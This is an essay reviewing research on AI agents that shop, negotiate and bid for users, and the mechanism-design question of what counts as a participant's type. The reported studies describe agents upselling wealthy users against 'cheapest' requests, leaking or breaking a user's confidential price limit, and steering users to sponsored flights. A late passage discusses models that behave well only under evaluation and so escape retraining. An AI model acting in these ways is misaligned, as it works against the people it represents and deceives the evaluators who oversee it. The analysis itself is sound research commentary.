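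An agent that explains its reasoning could state its assumption about the client, for instance that she has a moderate tolerance for risk, and she could then correct it. A single-letter answer gives her nothing to correct. A longer answer won't necessarily state the assumption either, since the models Hosseini and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the assumptions behind their choices. To test whether a stated assumption drives the choice, one could tell the agent that the client is bolder or more cautious than it assumed and ask it to choose again. If it keeps the same portfolio when the new description should lead to a different one, the assumption was probably not the reason for its choice.

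## Shopping agents that act on what they infer about the user

An agent that is asked about two portfolios and told nothing about the investor has to fall back on a default. A personal agent that can read its user's inbox can infer what she is like and choose accordingly. Its choices may then reflect its guesses about her rather than her instructions or a fixed habit of the model.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Et Tu, Brute?* by keeping the wording of each request the same and changing who made it. They ran 325,000 trials with thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

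### Thirty-two users with the same requests

In each trial, a fictional user named Alex wanted a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. The agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. Prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in the average price of the recommended options came from the agent's selection.

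The users differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, with two settings for each. The researchers used all 32 combinations, so half of the sixteen wealthy users had hourly or entry-level jobs, and half of the sixteen poor users were executives or senior professionals. The gap is the average price recommended to wealthy users minus the average recommended to poor users.

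Eight of the thirteen models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category where they gave enough valid answers. When agents could look up the whole profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gap for flights, at $198, and a gap of $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. For doctoral programmes, the largest reliable gap was $3,827 a year, from Qwen3.5-35B.

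GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B had flight gaps of only $13 and $14, but for different reasons. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but made little use of them, while Qwen3.5-2B looked them up in only 30%.

Agents with personal data raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users, compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user. For insurance, the average rose by $172 and fell by $14. When the request did not mention price, recommendations for poor users hardly changed, so the default for an unknown user was close to what the agents chose for a poor one, and signs of wealth moved recommendations away from that default.

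GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which users should get more expensive options, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. Hadfield and Koh's point about biases that do not average out may therefore apply even when users choose agents from different companies.

### What happened when agents saw less

The table shows the flight gap in dollars for three models. In the last three rows, the agents had no profile and could only read emails.

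| What the agent could see | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | 107 | 198 | 177 |
| Profile without finances | −11 | 4 | 17 |
| Profile without employment | 117 | 224 | 197 |
| Subject lines of emails only | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Two emails | 68 | 248 | 175 |
| All ten emails | 23 | 59 | 91 |

Hiding the user's finances nearly closed the gap, but hiding their employment widened it, with GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rising from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that hiding single attributes is not enough, because agents can infer wealth from the others.

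That may well be true of real users, but this comparison can't show it. The researchers combined every level of wealth with every kind of job, so jobs and wealth were unrelated among these 32 users. Once the finances were hidden, a wealthy user looked the same to the agent as the poor user who matched her on everything else, so the gap had to disappear. Outside the experiment, executives are usually richer than shift workers, so hiding a bank balance might leave much of the gap in place. The gap was wider without employment data probably because agents gave more weight to the finances they could still see, an explanation the paper also offers.

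The emails are better evidence that agents can infer wealth. Wealthy and poor users received messages with the same subject lines, but a wealthy user's tax email mentioned capital gains of $847,000 and a poor user's mentioned wages of $31,400. Claude and Gemini showed larger gaps between wealthy and poor users after two emails than after ten. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two about finances in 97% of trials. Restricting an agent's access can therefore leave it with little information about its user beyond her finances.

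### Requests for the cheapest flight

A request for the cheapest flight ranks flights by price, so the user's wealth should not affect the recommendation. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The agents had to list five flights, so even an agent that followed the instruction would average more than the cheapest fare of $91, but its average would be the same for both groups. In one trial, an agent read three emails about a user's finances and recommended a $601 business-class ticket instead of the $91 one.

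Asking for the cheapest flight worked much better with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, leaving gaps of $20 and $21, but it did not reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap at all. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) opens with a user who asks for the cheapest flight, but the $198 gap it then cites for Claude is an average over four kinds of request.

Asking for a flight under $200 brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents may interpret "cheapest" relative to what they think the user can comfortably afford, and a dollar limit leaves less room for that.

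Some people who ask for the "cheapest" flight would pay $10 more to avoid two changes of plane. An agent that allows for this may serve them better than one that takes the word literally, but it should make the same allowance for poor users and mention the cheaper flight. The models' replies rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else. Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, objects in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal."

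A user who knows about this habit has a reason to misstate her limit. She might ask for a flight under $200 when she would pay $300 for a good one, to stop the agent from upgrading her. Someone who read her request would underestimate what she was willing to pay.

### Requests that leave the price open

A user who asks an agent to "find me a flight" hasn't said how much comfort is worth to them, so the agent has to guess. Wealth is relevant evidence, since richer people can more easily pay for comfort. The researchers did not measure users' welfare, and their fictional users had no tastes to check the guess against. They call the result "adversarial delegation", but for open-ended requests the more expensive recommendations may have served users well.

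How much such a guess helps depends on how often it is right. Suppose a better seat costs $200 more, and that some wealthy users value the comfort at $300 and the others at $50. An upgrade leaves each user in the first group $100 better off and each user in the second $150 worse off, so upgrading all of them breaks even if 60% belong to the first group. Guesses as accurate as those in Project Swap, where agents and users agreed on 61% of pairs of books, would barely help. Since the agent recommends five flights anyway, it could include both kinds of seat and let the user choose.

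The agent may also upgrade her for reasons unrelated to her tastes. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes an experiment in which the system prompt instructed models to steer users towards sponsored airlines. The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $699. Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed to have high incomes and 48.6% of the rest. The blog objects that richer travellers might prefer the more expensive airline, and that the models were following the prompt. Both points are fair, but the prompt came from the platform, not the traveller. A record of her ticket would not show the sponsor's influence or the agent's guess about her income.

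### Learning tastes from past choices

A user's past choices are better evidence of her tastes than her bank balance. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn from such choices, using simulated customers whose preferences the researchers had set.

In each problem, the customer divides $100 between two assets with different prices. Only one of them will pay out, with equal chances for each, so buying both is a form of insurance. The customer values a purchase as

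(1/(2 + d)) × (utility of the better outcome) + ((1 + d)/(2 + d)) × (utility of the worse outcome)

Here d is *disappointment aversion*, the extra weight on the worse outcome. With d = 0, both outcomes count equally, and with d = 0.5, the worse one gets 60% of the weight. Each outcome's utility also allows for ordinary risk aversion, in effect through the same x^r as in the auction example.

The two traits lead to different purchases. Suppose r = 0.5 and one asset costs 40% more than the other. A customer with d = 0 buys 1.4² = 1.96 units of the cheaper asset for each unit of the more expensive one. A customer with d = 0.5 buys equal amounts of both unless the price difference exceeds 50%.

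The researchers showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 between 1 and 125 of a customer's past choices and asked for recommendations in 25 new problems. For a customer with typical tastes, GPT-5 needed only five choices to come within 5% of the ideal purchases on average, and another 120 did not bring it any closer. As the history grew, the risk aversion implied by its recommendations moved closer to the customer's own, but the implied disappointment aversion (d) was still about zero, when the true value was 0.1. An economist studying the purchases GPT-5 made for this customer would conclude that she had no disappointment aversion.

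Claude learned both traits for most kinds of customer, while Gemini improved mainly for those with strong disappointment aversion. Three standard machine-learning methods generally learned both, which shows that the choices contained enough information and that GPT-5 failed to use it. Some of the comparisons understate how accurate the models were, because Kim and colleagues often measure how far errors shrink between 5 and 125 choices. A model that is already accurate after five choices can therefore look like a poor learner.

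GPT-5 could misread a choice completely when it had very little evidence. One customer had spent nearly everything on asset A when it cost $1.94 and asset B cost $6.77. Based on this single choice, GPT-5 recommended A even when A was much more expensive than B. It had copied the label and missed the customer's interest in the lower price. With no past choices, it recommended whatever had the highest expected return.

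Models can also fail to use what they infer about a user. In *BayesBench* (2026), models could infer a user's hidden type from ratings of items with anonymous labels, but did not reliably use it to predict the user's other ratings accurately.

### What a seller can learn from the conversation

Accurate information about the user can also cost her money if it reaches the seller. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent talk to a seller's agent about wireless headphones for up to four turns. Another agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

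Some buyers' agents received a description of a person, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, with no dollar figure. The researchers had assigned each description one of six target values from $50 to $500. Other agents received one of those six amounts as a budget, with strict orders to keep it secret. Each version ran 360 times.

When the agents had descriptions, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of the target, from an average of $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile. When they had secret budgets, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar, from $111 to $222. The agents with descriptions had no number to leak, but they acted like the shoppers described. The student's agent hesitated over paying $40 more for a better model, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and did not object to the highest price. When the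 researchers removed occupations, hobbies and other clues to identity from the conversations, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar.

Alavi and Nozari conclude that no privacy instruction in the prompt can stop this kind of leak, but they did not test such an instruction with the descriptions. An agent told to hide its client's attitude to price might ask the audiophile's questions and still complain about the cost. The two versions also differ in both the information and the instruction to keep it secret, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

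The experiment also had no real consumers. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the reader, and the researchers chose the target values. Three descriptions they wrote for a $300 buyer produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The seller therefore learns the agent's picture of its user, which may differ from what she would pay. If a student is willing to spend $300 on headphones but her agent shops as if she had $50, the seller's mistake may get her a lower price.

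### Telling the other side the limit

An agent can also state the user's reservation value, which mechanism design normally assumes to be private. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures how often this happens and what it costs. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios, such as disputing a bill or selling a used item. The scripted counterparty normally concedes step by step, but if the agent reveals the user's reservation value, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and refuses to move.

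Across 17 open-weight models, agents disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes and agreed to terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26%. Sixteen of the models disclosed the limit more often than they broke it. The exception, Qwen3.5-0.8B, disclosed it in 2% of episodes and broke it in 26%, so a model that rarely discloses the limit may still break it more often.

In one episode, an agent sought a credit on an internet bill for a user who would accept no less than $145. It asked for $165 but added that the user would complain to the regulator unless the two sides agreed "at or above $145". The company's agent settled at $145.

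An agent that cared little about its user's money might also have settled at $145. Deleting the revealing sentence would show the difference. An agent that wanted the most for its user would then probably get more, while an indifferent one might still take $145. The deletion would change what the other side offers but not the agent's goal, which affects the offers it seeks or accepts.

Liu ran this test in reverse by taking the first message from each of two models and adding a sentence that revealed the user's limit. Surplus here runs from 0 for a deal at that limit to 1 for the best deal a faithful agent could get. Where both versions reached a deal and the agent had not revealed the limit by itself, the added sentence lowered the surplus by about 0.3. The model and its instructions were the same in both versions, so a different goal can't explain the loss. The size of the loss depends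 on the script, though, and Liu notes that language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

An agent may disclose its principal's limit because it is pursuing a different goal, such as pleasing the other side, or because it fails to infer that the limit is worth hiding. The sample prompt forbids the agent to pay more than $3,600 or mention an inheritance, but it doesn't mark the $3,600 as secret. Liu counts disclosure as a breach because an agent owes its principal confidentiality under agency law. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B Li and Shi's explicit loyalty prompt, the share of episodes with any confidential disclosure fell from 54% to 35%, but the share ending in a deal also fell, from 59% to 26%.

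Giving the agent a false limit keeps it from leaking the true one, but can also make it refuse offers the user would accept. If a user would accept a credit of $145 but tells the agent her minimum is $155, the agent will refuse $150, and anyone who reads the conversation will think that $150 was not enough for her.

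## What a mechanism designer should treat as the type

When a user gives her agent a false limit to keep the real one from leaking, she also changes what others in the market can learn about her. A designer then has to decide whether to base the rules on what the item is worth to her, what she typed, or how the model interpreted it.

### The revelation principle and the player it assumes

Much of mechanism design relies on a theorem from the 1970s called the *revelation principle*, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) credits to Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson. If any mechanism has an equilibrium that produces a certain outcome for each combination of participants' types, then a *direct mechanism*, in which participants only report their types, can produce the same outcomes in an equilibrium where everyone tells the truth.

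In the proof, the designer collects the reported types, works out which message each participant would have sent in the original mechanism, and applies the original rules to those messages. For example, if two risk-neutral bidders in the first-price auction each bid half their value, the direct version asks for their values and enters half of each as a bid. A bidder with a value of 60 who reports 60 gets a bid of 30, which she would have chosen herself, so she gains nothing by lying. A designer looking for the best mechanism can therefore search only among the truthful ones.

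Dube observes that an AI delegate does in practice what the designer does in this proof, since the user describes herself and the agent turns the description into a bid. But the proof works only because the designer enters the bid the participant would have chosen. If a delegate enters a different bid, its user may have a reason to lie to it, even in an auction where people who bid for themselves have no reason to lie.

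The theorem assumes a player who knows something the designer doesn't, gains or loses from the outcome, and chooses messages that serve her interests under the rules. An ordinary bidder meets all three conditions, but delegation splits them between the user and the model. The user knows what the item is worth to her and pays for it. The model chooses the bid and may know more than she does about the rivals or the goods, but it loses no money if the price is too high. If the auctioneer makes high bids more expensive, the user pays the extra, but the bid changes only if the model takes the new rule into account or she rewrites her instruction.

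### A biased bid in a second-price auction

Suppose a model always bids

bid = 0.8 × (instructed value) + 10

This is a blend of the instructed value, which has a weight of 0.8, and an anchor of 50. The model bids too little for items worth more than 50 and too much for items worth less.

Two users want the same item in a second-price auction. It is worth 100 to the first, 95 to the second, and nothing to the seller, so the surplus equals the winner's value. The table shows the outcomes.

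| Situation | Bids | Winner | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid for themselves | 100 and 95 | First | 95 | 100 |
| Both use the model | 90 and 86 | First | 86 | 100 |
| Only the first uses the model | 90 and 95 | Second | 90 | 95 |
| Both use it, and only the second corrects for its bias | 90 and 95 | Second | 90 | 95 |
| Both use it, and both correct for its bias | 100 and 95 | First | 95 | 100 |

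When both users rely on the model, the one who values the item more still wins, because the formula keeps bids in the same order as values. The bias only moves 9 from the seller to the winner. When values are low, though, the winner can pay more than the item is worth to her. If the item is worth 20 and 18 to the two users, the bids are 26 and 24.4, and the winner pays 24.4.

If only the first user has the model, she loses to a bidder who values the item less, and surplus falls by 5. A mixture of models can therefore reduce surplus when a single biased model shared by all bidders would not, even if each model's bias is modest.

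A user who knows the formula can choose an instruction that offsets it. The first user gives an instruction of 112.5 to get a bid of 100, since 0.8 × 112.5 + 10 = 100, and the second gives 106.25 to get a bid of 95.

The fourth row of the table shows that knowledge can also reduce the surplus if only some users have it. Compared with when neither user corrects for the bias, the second user gains 5 and the seller gains 4, but the first user loses the 14 she would have made.

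A user's knowledge of how the model bids can also go out of date. Suppose the vendor fixes the model so that it bids exactly the instructed value, but the first user keeps instructing 112.5. If a rival bids 108, she wins and pays 108 for an item worth 100.

### Four candidates

A designer could treat four different things as the type in this auction.

| Candidate | Who bears the payments | What a change of rules can alter | Stable when the prompt or rules change? | Whose welfare it measures |
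|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's true preferences | The user | What she writes, if she understands the delegate | Yes | The user's |
| The instruction as given | The user, whose true value may differ | Her reasons for writing it | No, since she can rewrite it | The user's, if it is honest and complete |
| The as-if utility of model and prompt together | The user, who may not share that utility | The bids, and sometimes the utility that fits them | Only if the delegate optimises consistently | Nobody's in particular |
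| The model's disposition alone | The user, unless the vendor is liable | Little, until someone retrains the model | Partly, but a new version can change it | The model's, if it has any |

A designer can treat **the user's true preferences** as the type. The first user's type is then 100, and her prompt is her strategy. The model's formula is part of the rules she faces, like the payment rule. The theory of incentives still applies, with one more step between the user and the outcome.

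Treating the model as part of the rules also makes it easier to find the source of a problem. Dube ran five models in a second-price auction, and all five bid the reported value, up to a ceiling of 300. Clients therefore had no reason to lie until Dube added the rule that shrank the part of any bid above 40. The most profitable report then averaged 1.54 times the true value. The auction was the same in both cases, so the incentive to lie came entirely from the restriction on the delegate.

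The objection is that users may not behave as this view assumes. Few people know how their delegate converts a number into a bid, and some haven't settled on a value. The employees in Project Deal had to form a value during a ten-minute interview, and a different interview might have led to a different number. An analysis that assumes well-informed users with fixed values will be too optimistic about such a market.

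A mechanism designer could treat the user's instruction, as given, as the type. This is practical because a platform can store the instruction and check the agent's conduct against it. If a user set a limit of $200 and the agent spent $250, anyone can see that something went wrong without guessing at her tastes.

But the user chooses her instruction, and her best choice depends on the model and the rules. Suppose the first user instructs her true value of 100, while the second corrects for the bias and instructs 106.25. A platform that gave the item to the user with the highest instructed value would give it to the second user, who values it less. If both users corrected, the platform would record a surplus of 112.5 from a sale that created 100. Many instructions, such as "find me a flight", also leave out the trade-off that matters, so the platform can't learn it from them.

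**The as-if utility of model and prompt.** An auctioneer sees bids, not prompts or tastes, so it could treat the model and its prompt as one bidder and infer a utility from what that bidder does. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) develop a theory that allows this in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They define an agent's type to include its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it has. The preferences may be literal or shorthand for coherent choices, and they say these depend on the agent's instructions in most settings. They also note that auctioneers raise revenue without understanding how human brains produce choices.

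The approach needs choices that stay coherent when the rules change. In the second-price auction, the first user's delegate behaves like a bidder with a value of 90. Suppose the seller switches to first-price rules and the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If the model keeps using its formula, it still bids 90. A risk-neutral optimiser would bid half its value here, so the delegate now looks like a bidder with a value of 180, even though the user, the prompt and the model are the same. The older language models came close to this pattern, as their bids barely changed across three payment rules.

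An as-if value can still predict bids as long as the model, prompts and rules stay the same. It is a poor guide to welfare, because the item is worth 100 to the person who pays, and nobody values it at 90 or 180.

The 0.8 and the 10 in the formula describe the model's disposition and are the same for every user. Anyone who knows them can predict how a group of users will fare, and a developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know them.

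Disposition is an awkward type for auction rules, though, because the auctioneer has no way to reward it. In the framework of Bergemann, Koh and Morris, the designer can train the model or restrict its permissions, so rewards need not cost money. An auctioneer's payments, however, go to and from the user. The vendor is usually the party with both a financial stake and power over the disposition, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* treats model providers as the agents and a regulator as the designer. A marketplace could do something similar by taking a deposit from vendors and keeping it if their delegates deviate from test instructions.

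A model's disposition also doesn't determine its bid without an instruction. The disposition can change with the format of the task, as it did for some models in the bargaining and investment experiments.

For an auction or a marketplace, the best choice of type is the user's true preferences, and the delegate's behaviour is then part of the rules. The user's preferences are the only candidate that stays the same when the prompt, the model or the payment rule changes, and they belong to the person who pays. With this choice, the designer has to measure the delegate's behaviour instead of assuming it is faithful.

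### Auctions in which the bidders are text generators

Some formal work starts from the model instead of the user. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) considers advertisers who share one piece of generated text, such as a resort and an airline that both want to feature in an ad for a Hawaii holiday. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits a single number as a bid. The auction runs once for every token, mixing the models' probabilities for that token and giving more weight to higher bidders.

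Suppose the choice is between "beach" and "flight". The resort's model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the airline's gives 0.2 and 0.8. If the bids are equal, the weighted average is 0.4 and 0.6. If the resort bids three times as much as the airline, the average is 0.5 and 0.5.

A language model gives probabilities, not amounts of money, so Dütting and colleagues assumed only a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. One mixture is better for an advertiser than another if it gives every token a probability at least as close to the one in the advertiser's own model, and errs in the same direction as the other mixture. For the resort, 0.7 and 0.3 is better than 0.8 and 0.2. The order doesn't rank 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.8 and 0.2, because the first gives "beach" too little weight and the second gives it too much.

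This is enough to rule out some auctions. With the weighted average, a higher bid always moves the text towards the bidder's model. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities can move a token's probability away from the one the bidder prefers. Suppose two advertisers' models both give a first token a probability of 0.5, but one gives two other tokens 0.4 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. If one advertiser bids zero, the first token's probability is 0.5. If she raises her bid to match her rival's, the logarithmic rule raises that probability to 5/9, even though both advertisers prefer 0.5.

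The partial order also supports a version of the second-price rule. For a given random draw, there is a threshold bid at which the token switches to one that would be more likely under the advertiser's model alone. The advertiser pays the threshold if they bid above it and nothing if they bid below it.

Dütting and colleagues prove a theorem they call a revelation principle, although no one reports a type in it. They require that an advertiser pays more exactly when she gets a better mixture, and that rivals' bids never reverse which of her own bids gets her the better mixture. Under these conditions, a designer can consider only auctions where a higher bid gives a better mixture. They also assume that each advertiser's model is publicly known, arguing that models are too opaque for an advertiser to distort one profitably.

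That assumption treats the model's probabilities as the advertiser's preferences, and therefore as its type. If training has made the resort's model assign a high probability to the word "paradise", the resort will pay to get more of it, whether or not the word sells rooms.

A later case study in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) extends the theorem from fractions to all real-valued bids, but it excludes bidders who are indifferent between two different mixtures, such as an advertiser who doesn't care whether the text uses "sea" or "ocean".

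Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), who include four of the token auction's five designers, define a type in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* as a preference and a private signal about the world. An advertiser might know both what a click is worth to her and how often people will click. They prove that payments based only on reports cannot always lead to the efficient outcome, and they let payments depend on data that arrive later, such as actual clicks. The same division suits delegates. An agent may bid low for a watch because its user doesn't much like it or because the agent suspects it is fake. An inspection after the sale could test the agent's suspicion, but it wouldn't show how much the user liked the watch.

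### When the prompt changes the valuation

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), describes an agent by a function that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over valuations. This is a useful way to write down the third candidate because it shows that one model can have as many as-if utilities as it has prompts.

The thesis then states a theorem that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism fails for such agents, since some set of prompts always gives at least one of them a reason to misreport. This mechanism generalises the second-price auction by charging each participant for the loss it causes the others.

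The proof doesn't establish this, because its payment formula has the wrong sign. In an auction for one item, the formula would pay the winner the runner-up's value instead of charging it. Any bidder would then have a reason to exaggerate, even a person with one fixed value and no prompt. Correcting the sign removes that reason. If one prompt leads a model to value an item at 100 and another leads it to value the item at 80, bidding 100 is a dominant strategy under the first prompt and bidding 80 is under the second. However, the item may not be worth either amount to the user.

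Guo proposes mechanisms that make the honest choice obvious at each step, and estimates that agents would still go wrong in them between 12.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 22.0% (Mixtral-8x22B) of the time. These estimates come from 500 instances of games in a benchmark called GTBench, so they describe old models playing games rather than delegates bidding for users. On these figures, most of the errors come from poor play, and reversals caused by a change of prompt account for only 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

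### Whether language models optimise

The revelation principle also assumes that players respond to incentives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that this assumption often fits language-model agents better than it fits humans, because developers explicitly train and deploy the agents to optimise objective functions. This is the paper's answer to the objection that even people don't maximise utility reliably.

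The argument from training to behaviour is too quick. Training adjusts a model so that its outputs score well on the training tasks, but the resulting model may work out the best action in a new situation or may just apply a learned rule of thumb. GPT-4o was told to maximise profit and still used first-price reasoning in a second-price auction. The newer models that bid within a few cents of their values support the argument much better, at least when the goal is explicit and the rules are clear.

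*The Confidence Game* (2026) provides a more direct test. An agent reports how confident it is, and a user decides whether to delegate to it. In one version, the agent stated what each possible report was worth under the objective in its prompt, and it sent the one it valued most 95.2% of the time. In another version, the agent had to predict how the user would respond to its reports. Wrong predictions caused some of the payoff it missed, but most of the loss came from reports that didn't follow from its own predictions. Whether the same kind of agent looks like an optimiser can therefore depend on which questions it is asked.

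Knowing that an agent optimises wouldn't settle what to treat as the type, because an agent can pursue a goal from its training as skilfully as one from its instructions. A bonus motivates a human employee because she keeps the money, but promising an AI delegate a tenth of the profit changes its bids only if its training or prompt makes the promise matter.

### Asking users for their values

The simplest remedy is to stop letting the model choose the bid. In a second-price auction, the platform can ask the user what the item is worth to her and enter that number as her bid. The agent can still search for items and explain the rules, but the formula with 0.8 and 10 no longer affects the price.

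This works for one item and a user who knows her preferences. In a *combinatorial auction*, where people bid on bundles, ten items make 1,023 possible bundles, more than anyone wants to value one by one. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes proxies that learn a bidder's preferences by asking questions in ordinary language. The proxies combine language models with an established algorithm for learning which bundles a bidder wants. In a purpose-built test environment, the best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with five times fewer queries than the classical methods.

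The fewer questions a proxy asks, the more it has to fill in itself, and it may use a trained default or a guess about what such a person usually likes. A proxy could reduce this risk by stating its guess as a choice ("Would you rather have A and B for 80, or C for 50?") and letting the user correct it. Dube also points out that Huang and colleagues assume users answer truthfully. A user who expects the proxy to bid too low for her has a reason to exaggerate in her answers, just as she would in a prompt.

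### Testing delegates before they bid

A marketplace could instead test each model before admitting it. If the model's bidding formula is linear and has no random variation, two trials are enough to determine it, such as a bid of 10 at an instructed value of 0 and a bid of 90 at an instructed value of 100. The marketplace can then publish the formula so that all users, not only the well-informed ones, can correct for it, or it can require the vendor to fix the model.

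Real delegates need to be tested in many more trials, with different values, payment rules and wordings. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, would have passed a test that used the standard description of a second-price auction but failed one that described a "price to win". Dube proves that computing exactly how much users could gain by misreporting is intractable in general, and suggests estimating the gain from samples instead. If a delegate multiplies every reported value by some factor, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many samples.

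Dube's certificate applies to one version of a model, because an update can change the bids. How often to retest depends on how far the bids have moved since the last test, and many tiny updates may not require one. The guarantee assumes that payoffs change gradually as bids change, which is often false in a single auction. If the rival bids 95, raising a bid from 94 to 96 increases the first user's profit from 0 to 5. The assumption is more reasonable for average profit over many rivals whose bids are spread out.

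A delegate may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris treat evaluations as reports about a model's type, and assume that a model can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. Some models may change their behavior because they understand that a test affects how people will use them. Others may do so without that understanding. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving, those that behave well only under observation are more likely to escape retraining.

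Whether testing helps then depends on how ability and bias are correlated. In one of their stylised examples, the designer uses an evaluation to decide which actions to allow. If more capable models are less biased, she can do as well as if she already knew each model's type, but if they are more biased, she can do no better than give every model the same permissions. A marketplace in the second case might set one spending limit for all delegates and ask users to approve anything above it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) similarly distinguishes what an agent can do from what the mechanism authorises it to do, and treats future permissions as an incentive.

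### Rules that tolerate small errors

A designer can also choose rules, such as those of the second-price auction, under which a slightly wrong bid does little harm. If every bid is within δ of its user's value, the winner's value is at most 2δ below the highest value. When only the first user has the biased model, no bid is off by more than 10, so the surplus loss is at most 20, and the actual loss is 5.

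A minimum price removes that protection. Suppose the item is worth 50 to the seller, who accepts no bid below 92, and the first user is the only bidder. Her delegate bids 90, which is 10 below her value of 100, so the item doesn't sell and a surplus of 50 is lost. A seller who sets minimum prices from years of human bids may therefore need to lower them when delegates start bidding.

Other rules make errors less likely in the first place. Novikov's (2026) survey of the field, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes a standard called *obvious strategy-proofness*. Wherever a participant might first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest must be at least as good as the best result of departing. An ascending clock auction meets this standard. If the item is worth 100 to a bidder and the price is 60, leaving earns her nothing, and staying until the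 price reaches 100 can't lose her money. A sealed second-price auction doesn't meet it, because bidding 100 earns her nothing if a rival bids more, while bidding 90 earns her 100 if the rival bids zero. Bidding 100 is still best, but to see why, she has to compare her bids while holding the rival's bid fixed. This theory would predict GPT-4o's much smaller errors in clock auctions.

If a sealed format is necessary, a better description of it may be enough. Zhu and colleagues tested this in a matching market where agents rank the places they want and move on to their next choice after each rejection. They explained to the agents that a rejection only redirects an agent and never eliminates it. With this explanation, the average error in the agents' complete rankings fell from 4.2% to 0.2%.

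Novikov also reviews guarantees that don't require truthfulness but limit the damage from strategic play. For example, with automated bidders that have budgets and spending targets, the second-price auction achieves at least half of the best possible result by the usual measure. Such guarantees generally cover bidders in equilibrium, and some extend to bidders who learn to minimise regret. They don't cover a delegate that keeps using one formula regardless of what it loses.

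Clearer rules and forgiving formats can correct a delegate's mistakes, but they don't supply a preference the user left out. A marketplace that changes its description should also warn users in advance, because users who inflate their instructions to offset low bids may otherwise overbid.
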